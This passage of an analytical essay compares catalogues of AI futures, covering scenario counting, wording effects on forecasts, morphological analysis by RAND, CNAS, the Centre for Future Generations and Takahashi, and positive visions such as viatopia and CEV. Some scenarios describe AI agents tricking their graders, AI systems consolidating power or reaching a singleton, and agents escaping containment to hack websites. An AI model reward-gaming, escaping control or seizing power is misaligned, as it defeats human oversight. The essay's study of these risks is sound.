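Catalogue authors also borrow from each other. The 73-entry list cites the scenarios summarised by Conn as an inspiration, and GLOBAÏA's "egalitarian utopia" has the same name as one of Tegmark's scenarios. If many catalogues contain the same kinds of AI rule, this may only be because their authors drew on the same sources.

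The share of scenarios in which humans lose control depends on which scenarios are counted. If humans lose control in 14 of the 26 coexistence scenarios, the share is 54%. Adding the eight takeover routes raises it to 22 of 34, or 65%, even though losing control has not become more likely.

Humans may well lose control, but the case for expecting it can't rest on the number of futures on a map. Mowshowitz's argument that competition would push people to hand decisions to AGIs is the right kind of reason, because its strength doesn't depend on how many futures the map includes.

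### From 9% to 91%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, show how easily the number of scenarios can mislead. They estimate a 0.4% chance that AGI will be doing almost all human work cheaply by 2043. Expecting the objection that this is overconfident, they ask what a neutral first guess would be.

They compare the problem to a 20-sided die that someone has weighted in an unknown way. If the possible outcomes are "20" and "not 20", splitting the probability evenly gives a 50% chance of rolling a 20. If the outcomes are the 20 faces, it gives 5%. Most people would find 5% more sensible, because the faces are alike as far as anyone knows.

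Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 22 outcomes for AGI. In 20 of them, something prevents or delays the transformation. For example, AGI remains too expensive, robot bodies never become reliable, or China invades Taiwan and chip production collapses. In the other two, the transformation happens. Weighting all 22 equally gives the transformation a probability of 2/22, or about 9%. They acknowledge that they could just as well have listed 20 outcomes with the transformation and two without, which would give 20/22, or about 91%.

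Less drastic changes to the list also affect the result. Three of the 20 failures involve war and two involve a pandemic. Merging each group into one outcome leaves 17 failures and raises the chance of transformation to 2/19, or 11%. Instead splitting each of the two successes by which of five countries got there first gives 10/30, or 33%. The future doesn't divide naturally into a set number of outcomes, so whoever writes the list decides how many there are.

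Splitting an outcome into versions should leave its total probability unchanged. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an AI that turns humanity into paper clips must divide that 10% between the conscious and unconscious versions in the 73-entry list. Counting entries breaks this rule because each split adds to the count. Humans survive in 43 of the list's 51 futures with AGI, but this doesn't mean they have an 84% chance of surviving AGI. Takeover routes are 8 of the 34 points on GLOBAÏA's map, or 24%, which isn't the probability of a takeover either. In a survey that GLOBAÏA cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. These two forecasts cover different outcomes and may both be wrong, but they are estimates of likelihood, unlike the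 shares of entries.

Despite their own warning, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the transformation is unlikely because many more paths fail than succeed. This doesn't follow, because a single path could be more likely than all the others combined. Their 0.4% comes from multiplying ten estimates, so its accuracy depends on those estimates, and the list of 22 outcomes adds no support.

### How wording moves people's estimates

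People who know nothing about a question tend to give an equal chance to every possibility they have in mind. Psychologists call this an ignorance prior. It changes with how the question divides the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested the effect on 603 Americans by repeating experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003.

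In one study, about half of the participants estimated how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, a wording that suggests two outcomes. The rest estimated how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but the median answer was 24% for the first and 15% for the second.

The effect also appeared when participants had some relevant information. They read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten.

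Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and some didn't appear at all. Wording made no clear difference to participants' estimates of the chance that a particular share would rise the most among the 30 in the Dow Jones index, or to whether they preferred $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's share rose the most. Ding and Feldman therefore give good evidence that how outcomes are divided can change the numbers people state, but not that it changes what they do.

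*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper that models how people judge probabilities, describes their estimates as drifting towards 1/M, where M is the number of alternatives they consider. The drift is stronger when people know less. It would pull estimates towards 20% for each of five scenarios, 8% for each of twelve and 1.4% for each of 73. The experiments concerned everyday matters such as weather and sport. People know far less about the world after AGI, so the effect there could be large.

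Arranging scenarios as a tree can also influence the probabilities people assign to them. If someone with no information gave each answer in Aaronson and Barak's tree an even chance, they would put AI-Fizzle at 50% and each of the other four worlds at 12.5%. If they saw the same five worlds as a list and gave each an equal chance, they would put AI-Fizzle at 20%. The Metaculus estimates for the five worlds all lie between 12% and 27%, so the format may have influenced them, although forecasters could also have reached similar numbers by careful thought.

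Vivid detail can distort estimates too. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing" and how many had "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but people gave a higher number for the "ing" words, which are easier to think of. "Terminator AI", the scenario in the 73-entry list where military robots turn on all of humanity, could seem likelier than it should for the same reason. It is only one way AI might kill everyone, so it can't be more likely than AI killing everyone by any means.

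A forecaster can limit these effects by first estimating the probability of broad outcomes, such as whether humans survive AGI, and then dividing the probability of each among more detailed scenarios. The estimated chance of extinction then can't rise just because someone adds another extinction scenario to the list. The choice of broad outcomes may also affect the results, which the forecaster can check by repeating the exercise with different ones.

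### Coverage or a list one can remember

A long list is useful mainly because it brings up possibilities people would otherwise miss. One commenter recommended the 73-entry list to anyone who is very confident in a single future. Making even a fairly short catalogue can help. The endgame ranking's author noticed several new possibilities while making it.

Long lists are hard to use for decisions. Comparing every pair of futures takes 10 comparisons for five scenarios, 66 for twelve and 2,628 for 73. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. The think tank chose them to be diverse as well as plausible, so that policymakers could test a policy against each one. Five tests are manageable, but a policy could pass them all and still fail in a future that the list leaves out.

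Software can make a long list easier to use. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* has a button that generates a random future. Its author used it and decided that his own probabilities were too high, because the futures it produced were too crazy. This mistake is easy to make. If a list has 40 independent developments and a reader gives each a modest 10% chance, the average future contains four of them, and only 1.5% of futures contain none.

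For most decisions, it makes sense to search a long list and then choose a few scenarios that would call for different actions. Which scenarios to choose depends on the decision. Diplomats negotiating a ban on AGI should look closely at the ten ways humanity might prevent it, but a group working on animal welfare could safely treat those ten as one. That group would instead need to separate the first and fourth endgames, which differ mainly in whether anyone but humans counts.

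## Scenario sets derived from combined variables

A long list contains only the futures that its author and commenters happened to think of. Morphological analysis, which combines the values of several variables, can also turn up futures nobody would have thought to write down. It has six steps:

1. Choose the variables, such as the economy or the political system.
2. List the values each variable can take.
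3. Cross the values to get every combination.
4. Strike out pairs of values that can't occur together, along with every combination that contains them.
5. Group similar survivors and pick a few distinct ones.
6. Write each of them up as a description of a world.

The fourth step keeps the work manageable because there are far fewer pairs of values than full combinations. Ten variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs to check.

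### From 5,760 combinations to ten

Haqq-Misra and colleagues used this method for their scenarios of Earth in a thousand years. Besides the grid for the economy, politics and society, they built one for technology. Its five variables are how far technology and the biosphere overlap (five values), how many centres technology has in space (four), whether it evolved or was planned (two), how much it does without people (three) and how small its connected parts are (three).

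| | Economy, politics and society | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 3 | 5 |
| Combinations | 16 | 360 |
| Pairs to check | 20 | 113 |
| Pairs kept | 12 | 63 |
| Combinations left | 3 | 11 |
| Groups after merging similar ones | 3 | 6 |

The researchers scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). Rejecting one pair can eliminate many combinations. For example, if a way of overlapping with the biosphere is incompatible with a certain number of centres, that rules out 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 technology combinations.

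In the first grid, the researchers kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, but in the technology grid they kept only pairs that scored 3. They mention that fewer technology scenarios would make the later analysis easier. That is a fair practical reason for a stricter standard, but it has no bearing on whether the discarded worlds are possible.

Together the two grids had 5,760 combinations (16 × 360), of which 33 (3 × 11) remained. The researchers then gave each half of a scenario a "myth", a phrase describing what drives the civilisation, such as "survival of the fittest" or "living parallel to machines". They kept only the 16 combinations whose two myths seemed compatible, then merged similar ones to leave ten, or 0.17% of the original number.

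The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at several stages. It put each pair of values into words and gave arguments for and against the pair's consistency. Later it drafted a description of 300 to 500 words for each of the ten worlds. The researchers say this saved significant time, but some of Claude's assessments were wrong, so they reviewed every pair and made the decisions themselves. If a draft contradicted its scenario's assumptions, they prompted Claude to revise it until the contradiction was gone, and then edited the result. Claude may still have influenced the selection, since reading a fluent argument about a pair before scoring it could change the score a person gives.

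### Abundance without autocrats

The three combinations that survived in the first grid are:

- scarcity, rule by one and a hierarchical society
- scarcity, rule by few and a hierarchical society
- abundance, rule by all and a distributed society

The first grid began with the economy and politics as separate variables, but in all the scenarios the researchers kept, abundance and shared power always occur together. This excludes every world in which machines produce plenty of everything and a small group owns the machines. Such a world is logically consistent, and Tegmark's enslaved god scenario is one example if the AI's owners keep power to themselves.

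Combining the grids had a similar result. In four of the eleven technology combinations, fully autonomous machines deal with each other and the world without human involvement. These four remain only alongside abundance and rule by all, in the scenarios "Deus Ex Machina" and "Out of Eden". The set's only autocracy, "Big Brother is Watching", has the kind of technology that existed in 2024. No scenario combines autocracy with autonomous machines, although that combination is one of the dangers in Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia.

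Haqq-Misra and colleagues can defend these deletions. They meant to remove unlikely worlds as well as impossible ones, and they wanted to know what astronomers might detect from another star. At that distance, an autocracy's machines could look much like a democracy's. But anyone using their ten scenarios as a catalogue of AI futures would have to restore the missing worlds. They would also have to drop some of the assumptions all ten share, one of which is that humans haven't split into several species.

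Because the researchers published the score of every pair, a critic can find the step that eliminated a scenario and dispute it. Readers of an ordinary list can't tell whether its author rejected a missing scenario or never thought of it.

### Nine questions for policymakers

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) applies morphological analysis to a much nearer future. It presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios for testing policies.

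The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 variables that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. It then looked for variables that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It set aside some as mainly causes of the others, including a public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan, and some as mainly effects, including job losses. Nine yes-or-no questions remained:

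- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks that take more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Are there guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that has become too capable for humans to judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
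- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits?

These questions allow 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. The team describes four exclusions. It ruled out government arms races in worlds where AI can't speed up AI research, because AI would then probably not become a national security priority. It ruled out worlds with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. It set aside worlds with neither automated AI research nor a solution to alignment, because misalignment is less dangerous there. It also left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models are not misused on a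 large scale.

Only the second of these comes close to a contradiction, and even there a Chinese developer more than a year ahead of everyone else would arguably fit both definitions. The argument about arms races is weak, because governments can race for a technology that nobody has yet, as they did for the atomic bomb. The exclusion about alignment is odd if taken literally, because it would mean AI research could stall only in worlds that had solved alignment.

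The team says it left out harmless downloadable models for a different reason. It considers such worlds plausible but finds misuse more relevant to policy. This makes sense if the aim is to prepare for trouble, but an official who used these combinations to decide whether to restrict downloadable models would find only worlds in which the powerful ones do great harm.

Together, the four exclusions would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations team grouped these into about ten narratives, a number it thought would cover the range without overwhelming readers. It looked for "must-have" situations, such as a conflict between the United States and China, and gave a variation its own scenario only if it would matter to decision-makers. The team therefore made most of its selection by judging which stories mattered, whereas Haqq-Misra and colleagues eliminated more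 than 99% of their combinations through pair scores.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some feedback suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff. The set now includes both versions. The team also revised an ending after Chinese developers released competitive downloadable models. These changes probably improved the scenarios, but they mean that nobody could reconstruct the final set from the nine questions alone.

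### Five scenarios with two endings each

The Centre for Future Generations introduces the five scenarios with two simpler variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. These variables allow only four combinations, so at least two of the scenarios must share a combination and differ in the longer list of variables or in the story.

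In "Plateau", AI runs short of good data, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than anyone has used for a public model. In the ending "A Bright Winter", the attempt brings only modest gains. Investors pull out, but AI remains cheap and useful, and society has time to adapt. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the attempt succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. Researchers remove its guardrails, criminals use it to automate hacking, and governments hastily ban the publication of large models.

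The two endings differ both in how capable AI becomes and in whether people misuse it, so a reader can't tell from comparing them how much of the harm comes from making the model downloadable. The set would need a third ending in which the attempt succeeds and the guardrails hold, but the team chose to leave out that kind of world.

The other scenarios also have two endings each. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate, which leads either to an economy that grows through tireless digital workers or to "Silicon Blackmail", in which even governments can't challenge the companies. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident slows development, and in one ending, "Licensed Utopia", progress is steady but controlled. "Arms Race" ends in the standoff or in a war that begins with an invasion of Taiwan. In "Take-off", AI reaches superintelligence, and in one ending, "Loss of Control", AI systems try to consolidate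 their power.

The team decided against giving the scenarios probabilities, but one of its key takeaways is that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely. It argues that existing AI could already transform work and culture if people adopted it widely. That argument may be right, but it would be just as strong if the set contained only non-disruptive scenarios, so the scenarios don't support the forecast.

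The graphs that accompany the scenarios show the size of the largest training run each year and a score on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does machine-learning research. The graphs make the scenarios easier to compare but aren't evidence for them, because the team chose the growth rates to suit the stories. Those rates range from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off before later slowdowns.

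One advantage of scenarios with dates is that people can check them. In Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. However, *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes AI as still progressing steadily. Plateau's timetable therefore looks wrong, although AI progress could still level off later.

### Four outcomes derived from their causes

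Instead of crossing the features of a future world, one can start from what would cause it. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a paper he first presented in Japanese in 2018, describes four outcomes:

- **Singleton:** One superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents.
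- **Multipolar:** A singleton is technically possible, but treaties, other political factors or the interactions between AIs prevent one, at least for the time being.
- **Ecosystem:** AI stops improving before any system can dominate. Many AIs depend on each other, and people depend on them so heavily that nobody can shut them all down, much like today's power grids.
- **Upper bound:** AI designed by humans never reaches the human level or works autonomously without instructions.

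Takahashi assumes that people will develop any technology that physics allows if they invest enough, much like Bostrom in his Technological Completion Conjecture. He then identifies six constraints that could limit AI.

| Constraint | How it could limit AI |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Matching human versatility might be too difficult or expensive |
| Self-improvement | An AI can redesign itself efficiently only if it consists of parts it can improve more or less separately |
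| Energy | Erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy |
| Physical infrastructure | Better hardware requires experiments, which take time |
| Relative advantage | Slightly better predictions may require vastly more computing power |
| Locality | No signal travels faster than light |

On Takahashi's rough figures, a computer could be about a thousand times as energy-efficient as the brain before it reached the physical limit. Erasing one bit takes at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of energy, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Takahashi puts the minimum for one ordinary calculation at roughly 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. He estimates that the brain does about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second on 10 watts, which is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules for each.

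Energy limits therefore don't rule out human-level AI, but an AI far beyond that level would need a great deal of energy to run on conventional computers. Some kinds of computing avoid this limit because they don't erase information, but it is uncertain when they will be usable on a large scale.

Takahashi doubts that a small lead would be decisive, mainly because of the constraint on relative advantage. To dominate its rivals, an AI has to predict what they will do, and the computation this takes can grow exponentially with how far ahead it looks. If each further step doubles the computation, an AI with 1,000 times its rival's computing power could look only about ten steps further ahead, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. But an AI could also get far ahead by luck and make its lead permanent before its rivals caught up.

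Signal delay limits an AI that spreads out to gain more computing power. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, not much less than the brain's response time of about 0.1 seconds. A global AI that had to bring all its information together before acting therefore could not react much faster than a person. It could place copies of itself around the world to react locally, but they would still need time to communicate before agreeing on anything.

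If AI can't become autonomous at a reasonable cost or by improving itself, the result is the upper bound scenario. A singleton requires an AI to overcome or avoid all six constraints, which it could do by seizing most of the world's computing power or by repeatedly improving its own hardware. If AI becomes autonomous but some constraint keeps every system from becoming dominant, the result is an ecosystem.

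The six constraints don't determine whether the world becomes a singleton or stays multipolar, because a singleton is technically possible in both cases. Takahashi suggests that the outcome may depend on whether designers can limit AI's tendency to acquire resources. That is a seventh condition, and whether designers would use such limits depends partly on politics.

A great strength of this approach is that researchers can investigate the causes now, such as whether AI designs split into separate parts or how quickly new hardware improves. The answers make some outcomes more plausible than others. For example, the upper bound looks much weaker than it did in 2018, because Aaronson has described agents that broke out of containment and hacked websites without waiting for instructions.

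The weakness of Takahashi's outcomes is that they leave open most of the results people care about. For example, Tegmark's benevolent dictator and a single conquering AI are both singletons. Takahashi also acknowledges that an ecosystem of superintelligences differs from a multipolar world only in whether one superintelligence could still gain a decisive advantage. The inhabitants might not be able to tell which of the two they lived in.

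### Which humans are in control?

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), derives eight scenarios from two variables: how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it.

| | The US gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
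| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "The New '90s", the United States develops AGI and other countries trail. In "Cold War 2", several actors develop it, and America's rivals, especially China, gain the most. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development by several actors after what RAND describes as a large-scale AI malfunction.

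Many catalogues would count both The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage as worlds in which humans are in control. Tegmark's question about control has the same answer whether the AI obeys Washington, Beijing or everyone. Yet people who agree that humans should stay in charge may disagree about which humans. Separating these cases also helps explain why governments might take risks with AI. If leaders see a rival's AGI as almost as bad as an uncontrolled one, they have a reason to keep racing even when they know it is dangerous.

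Other sets divide human control differently. Haqq-Misra and colleagues sort scenarios by whether one, few, all or none rule, and the Centre for Future Generations includes a scenario in which companies have more power than governments. These divisions are largely independent, since a single ruler could be American or Chinese, and a small ruling group could consist of officials or executives.

RAND's division still treats each country as a single actor, but the United States could gain power while most Americans lost it to a president, an agency or a company. Pavel and colleagues consider citizens' wellbeing and the relationship between government and industry where they think these are particularly important. But neither is an axis, so a free America and a tyrannical one could both belong in the first column. The third column is just as broad, because states could lose power to a company,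 a terrorist group or the AGI itself.

The columns also reflect an American point of view. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world. They fold it into the first two columns because such gains often favour one side. For someone in Brazil or Nigeria, that shared gain could easily matter more than which side is ahead.

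Pavel and colleagues fill every cell of their grid without striking out impossible pairs, but they warn that the variables affect each other. If training AI becomes cheaper, for example, more actors can develop AGI, which makes it harder for the United States to dominate. The scenario in which the United States gains power from a close race therefore also assumes that developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but Washington and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips and data. It further assumes that defences keep pace with new weapons, so no country can use AGI to upset the military balance quickly.

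The report is probably most useful for spelling out such assumptions. A reader who doubts that chip restrictions would work, or that government agencies could adopt AGI quickly, knows which scenario to doubt. The choice of scenarios is less well supported. Pavel and colleagues drafted them from published work and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They looked for the futures with the greatest impact, even improbable ones, and acknowledge that they may have inherited the experts' blind spots.

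### AGI without automatic dominance

CNAS also studies how AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. The world could pass through all four in turn, so they aren't a set of alternative futures.

The third phase combines two worlds that Pavel and colleagues separate, one in which only the United States has AGI and one in which only China does. Combining them shows what holds whichever country is ahead, such as the temptation for the other to catch up by any means. But CNAS has to separate the two when it gives advice. It recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and run an exercise on when to intervene to stop China from developing it.

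CNAS argues that having AGI wouldn't automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. CNAS proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects. These could oppose each other; for example, AGI might make a country richer while job losses severely divided it politically.

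This is a good reason to keep possession of AGI and gains in power as separate variables, as Pavel and colleagues do. It also makes the lower row of their grid look incomplete. If the United States led the development of AGI but failed to use it well, a rival could gain the most from cheaper copies. That scenario fits the cell where one actor leads and America's adversaries gain power, but Pavel and colleagues use that cell for Chinese dominance.

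CNAS adds that its phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. Pavel and colleagues' grid has the same problem if Cowen is right that there is no clear threshold for AGI.

### What the method leaves to judgement

In morphological analysis, the analyst starts with every combination of the chosen values. This helps find gaps, like the seven in Tegmark's catalogue, but it can't make up for a missing variable. None of the sets described here has a variable for whether AI is conscious. The Centre for Future Generations considered whether people would believe AI was conscious, but dropped the question because it seemed to matter mainly for the chances and details of an international agreement.

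People who consider the same variable can use it differently. Takahashi's singleton depends on whether an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. The Centre for Future Generations left that variable out of its nine because it considered such an advantage a likely effect of superintelligence. Takahashi doubts, for physical reasons, that even a very capable AI would gain one. If he is right, the Centre should have kept it as a separate variable. Choosing variables therefore means assuming a theory about what causes what, and analysts need to defend that theory before combining the variables.

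Checking only pairs of answers can also miss impossible worlds. The Centre's rule about front-runners excludes any world with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no international agreement. Any two of those answers can occur together, so a check limited to pairs would have missed the problem. Checking every group of three takes more work. Haqq-Misra and colleagues would have had to check 16 triples in their first grid and 367 in the technology grid, slightly more than the 360 full combinations in that grid.

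The final selection is the hardest part to defend, because several good selections are usually possible. Haqq-Misra and colleagues accept that other researchers could start from the same inputs and describe different worlds. They see this as a sign of how uncertain the distant future is, not as a weakness of the method. That is reasonable for the details of a story, but if two teams kept entirely different combinations, readers would have little reason to trust either set to cover the range of possibilities. A simple test would be to give the same grid to two teams working separately and compare their selections.

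Analysts can also publish the combinations they discarded in the final selection, with a reason for each, so that readers with different concerns can replace some of the chosen scenarios. An official deciding whether to restrict downloadable models could add the scenarios in which such models do no serious harm, and a Brazilian diplomat could give RAND's fifth outcome its own column.

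## A 2026 map of positive visions

Most catalogues mix futures people want with futures they fear, but *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers only futures that somebody hopes for. Its author sorted existing proposals into five clusters and used Claude to help draft and edit the text. The author uses "post-AGI" to mean that advanced AI has dramatically reshaped the economy and society, whatever its exact abilities.

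Leaders of AI companies tend to describe a good future as one with cured diseases, clean energy and less work. Hardly anyone objects to these goals, but they don't settle who governs. The author also doubts that AI could cure cancer without changing everything else, because somebody would push it further. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) likewise argues that averting an apocalypse isn't enough and that people must decide which transformations they want.

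| Cluster | How it works | Key assumption | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | AI makes people so rich, and deals so easy to strike, that cooperation pays better than conflict | People care more about how much they have than about having more than others | What prevents a scramble for power before abundance arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities follow their own ideals, and anyone may leave | Leaving stays possible even if some parties are vastly more capable than others | Who enforces the right to leave |
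| Waypoint futures | Humanity postpones permanent choices and keeps learning | The learning is worth more than the delay costs | How to become safe without making permanent choices |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection | AI can do this without distorting their wishes | How anyone could check the result |
| Cosmic bargains | AI successors leave humans a limited share of the universe | Humans have leverage, or the AIs have their own reasons to agree | Where the leverage comes from |

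The clusters can be combined. For example, humans could run their share of a divided cosmos on liberal principles, or they could reflect for a long time and then let AI extrapolate their wishes.

### When war becomes a bad bargain

The abundance cluster relies on a change in incentives. Once people are very rich, a bigger share adds little to their lives, but they could still lose everything in a war.

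Suppose, as an invented example, that two rivals each own 10 units of wealth. The winner of a war would own 20, and the loser would keep 1. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, attacking makes sense only for a rival with more than a 77% chance of winning. If AI raises both fortunes to 10,000 and the loser would still keep only 1, that threshold rises to 93%. But for a rival that values every unit equally, the threshold is 47% before AI and 50% after, so abundance hardly discourages war. Abundance also does nothing to reduce conflict between people who each want to be richer or more admired than everyone else, since only one of them can come first.

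Two other conditions support the cluster. AI agents could find trading partners, establish facts, negotiate and enforce agreements at very low cost. Defence would also have to take fewer resources than attack, or somebody could profit by robbing the people who cooperate.

Some conflicts would remain despite all this. If two groups claim the same holy site, the standard proposal is a lottery, but its supporters haven't worked out who would run it or how to make the loser accept the result. Bargaining also starts from what each party already owns, so it can be efficient and still leave latecomers with very little.

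A bigger problem is that the incentives to cooperate are strongest after abundance arrives, while the temptation to seize power is probably strongest just before, when AI is already very capable and a lead might be decisive. The prospect of abundance could restrain people during those years only if they found it credible.

### The right to leave

The central principle of liberal pluralism is that no agent, however wise, may impose its values on others. This vision doesn't depend on people finding cooperation profitable. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a world like this a meta-utopia, in which many communities pursue different ideals and their members are free to leave.

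A right to leave needs an enforcer strong enough to overrule any community, and people can't opt out of the enforcer's authority. Liberal states already have this problem, but after AGI the enforcer might have to restrain beings far more capable than itself. It might also have to regulate who gets created, because a community of digital minds could design its members never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going, without technically violating their right to do so.

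In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) describes how pluralism could decay even with an enforcer. He uses two variables: how well a culture preserves itself and how easily people and ideas cross its borders. If cultures are strong and borders fairly open, meta-utopia can last. If cultures are weak and borders open, one culture may take over, perhaps through propaganda that AI tailors to each person's weaknesses. If cultures are strong and borders closed, each community becomes a sealed enclave where AI screens every incoming message. Weak cultures behind closed borders could lose their identities and stagnate.

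Reducing one of the first two dangers can increase the other. A community that fears a cultural takeover will build stronger barriers, and strong enough barriers also keep its own members in. Technology that favours defence, which pluralists often hope for, can therefore abolish the right to leave as surely as conquest can if communities use it to keep out ideas.

Ramsahoye also worries about a world where communities stay different forever, with no process for improving on them. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has suggested that free choice would let the best societies win out over time. This works only if people move to societies that are better, rather than just more seductive.

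### Viatopia and the Better Futures essays

MacAskill's own proposal, set out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), belongs to the waypoint cluster. He defines a viatopia as a stage that puts society on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares it to education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but past designs, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian to later generations. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, because it doesn't help people decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and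 security.

A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people eventually aim for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and help better arguments win. MacAskill and Ord have promoted one version, the "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then debates what the best society would be.

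MacAskill defines viatopia numerically in a footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a newsletter version of the essay. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He sets that outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

This definition is generous. If extinction has a value of zero, a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify. MacAskill's other definition, for people who don't think value can be measured this way, requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The same society would fail this second definition, which fits the idea of a safe waystation much better.

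MacAskill's Better Futures essays give a reason to want more than survival. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026), he argues in the first essay that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring survival, and in the second that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target.

Whether to prioritize ensuring humanity's survival or improving the futures in which it survives depends on how hard it is to reach a near-best future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and the average surviving future is worth 10% of the best one. The expected value is 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of the surviving futures would raise it to 16%. But if the average surviving future is worth 90% of the best, guaranteeing survival adds 18 percentage points, while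 making the surviving futures as good as the best adds only 8.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one trajectory, for example by preventing an autocracy after AGI. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds rules for deep space and rights for AIs. These proposals give the idea some practical content, because a government could work on any of them without knowing what the best society is.

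One reader objected to MacAskill's frequent use of "we", because most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion he wants and even the enlightened rarely agree. This is a fair criticism of any plan that needs universal consensus, but a viatopia needs agreement only on how to keep the question open. Another reader asked whether a safe, aligned superintelligence wouldn't answer it much better than humans. MacAskill thinks superintelligence might make the period of reflection quite short.

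### Coherent extrapolated volition

Preference extrapolation has AI do more of that reflection. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he describes as what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wish to be. A patient who demands antibiotics for a viral infection wants to get well, so a helpful doctor acts on that wish instead of the request. CEV would apply the same reasoning to all humanity.

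Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would extrapolate people's wishes and look for coherence, meaning strong agreement that strong disagreement doesn't cancel out. Yudkowsky designed it to be cautious. It would need a great deal of agreement to act, but less to veto something that people would predictably regret. If it couldn't find enough agreement, it should fail visibly. A "Last Judge" could also stop it before it did anything irreversible. CEV is only a starting procedure, meant to bring about whatever humanity would want next.

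CEV would do less where people disagree, which answers the common complaint that humanity doesn't agree on anything. But it doesn't specify whose wishes count. Including animals or digital minds could change the result completely, and the programmers would have to make that choice before they had any results from the process to guide them.

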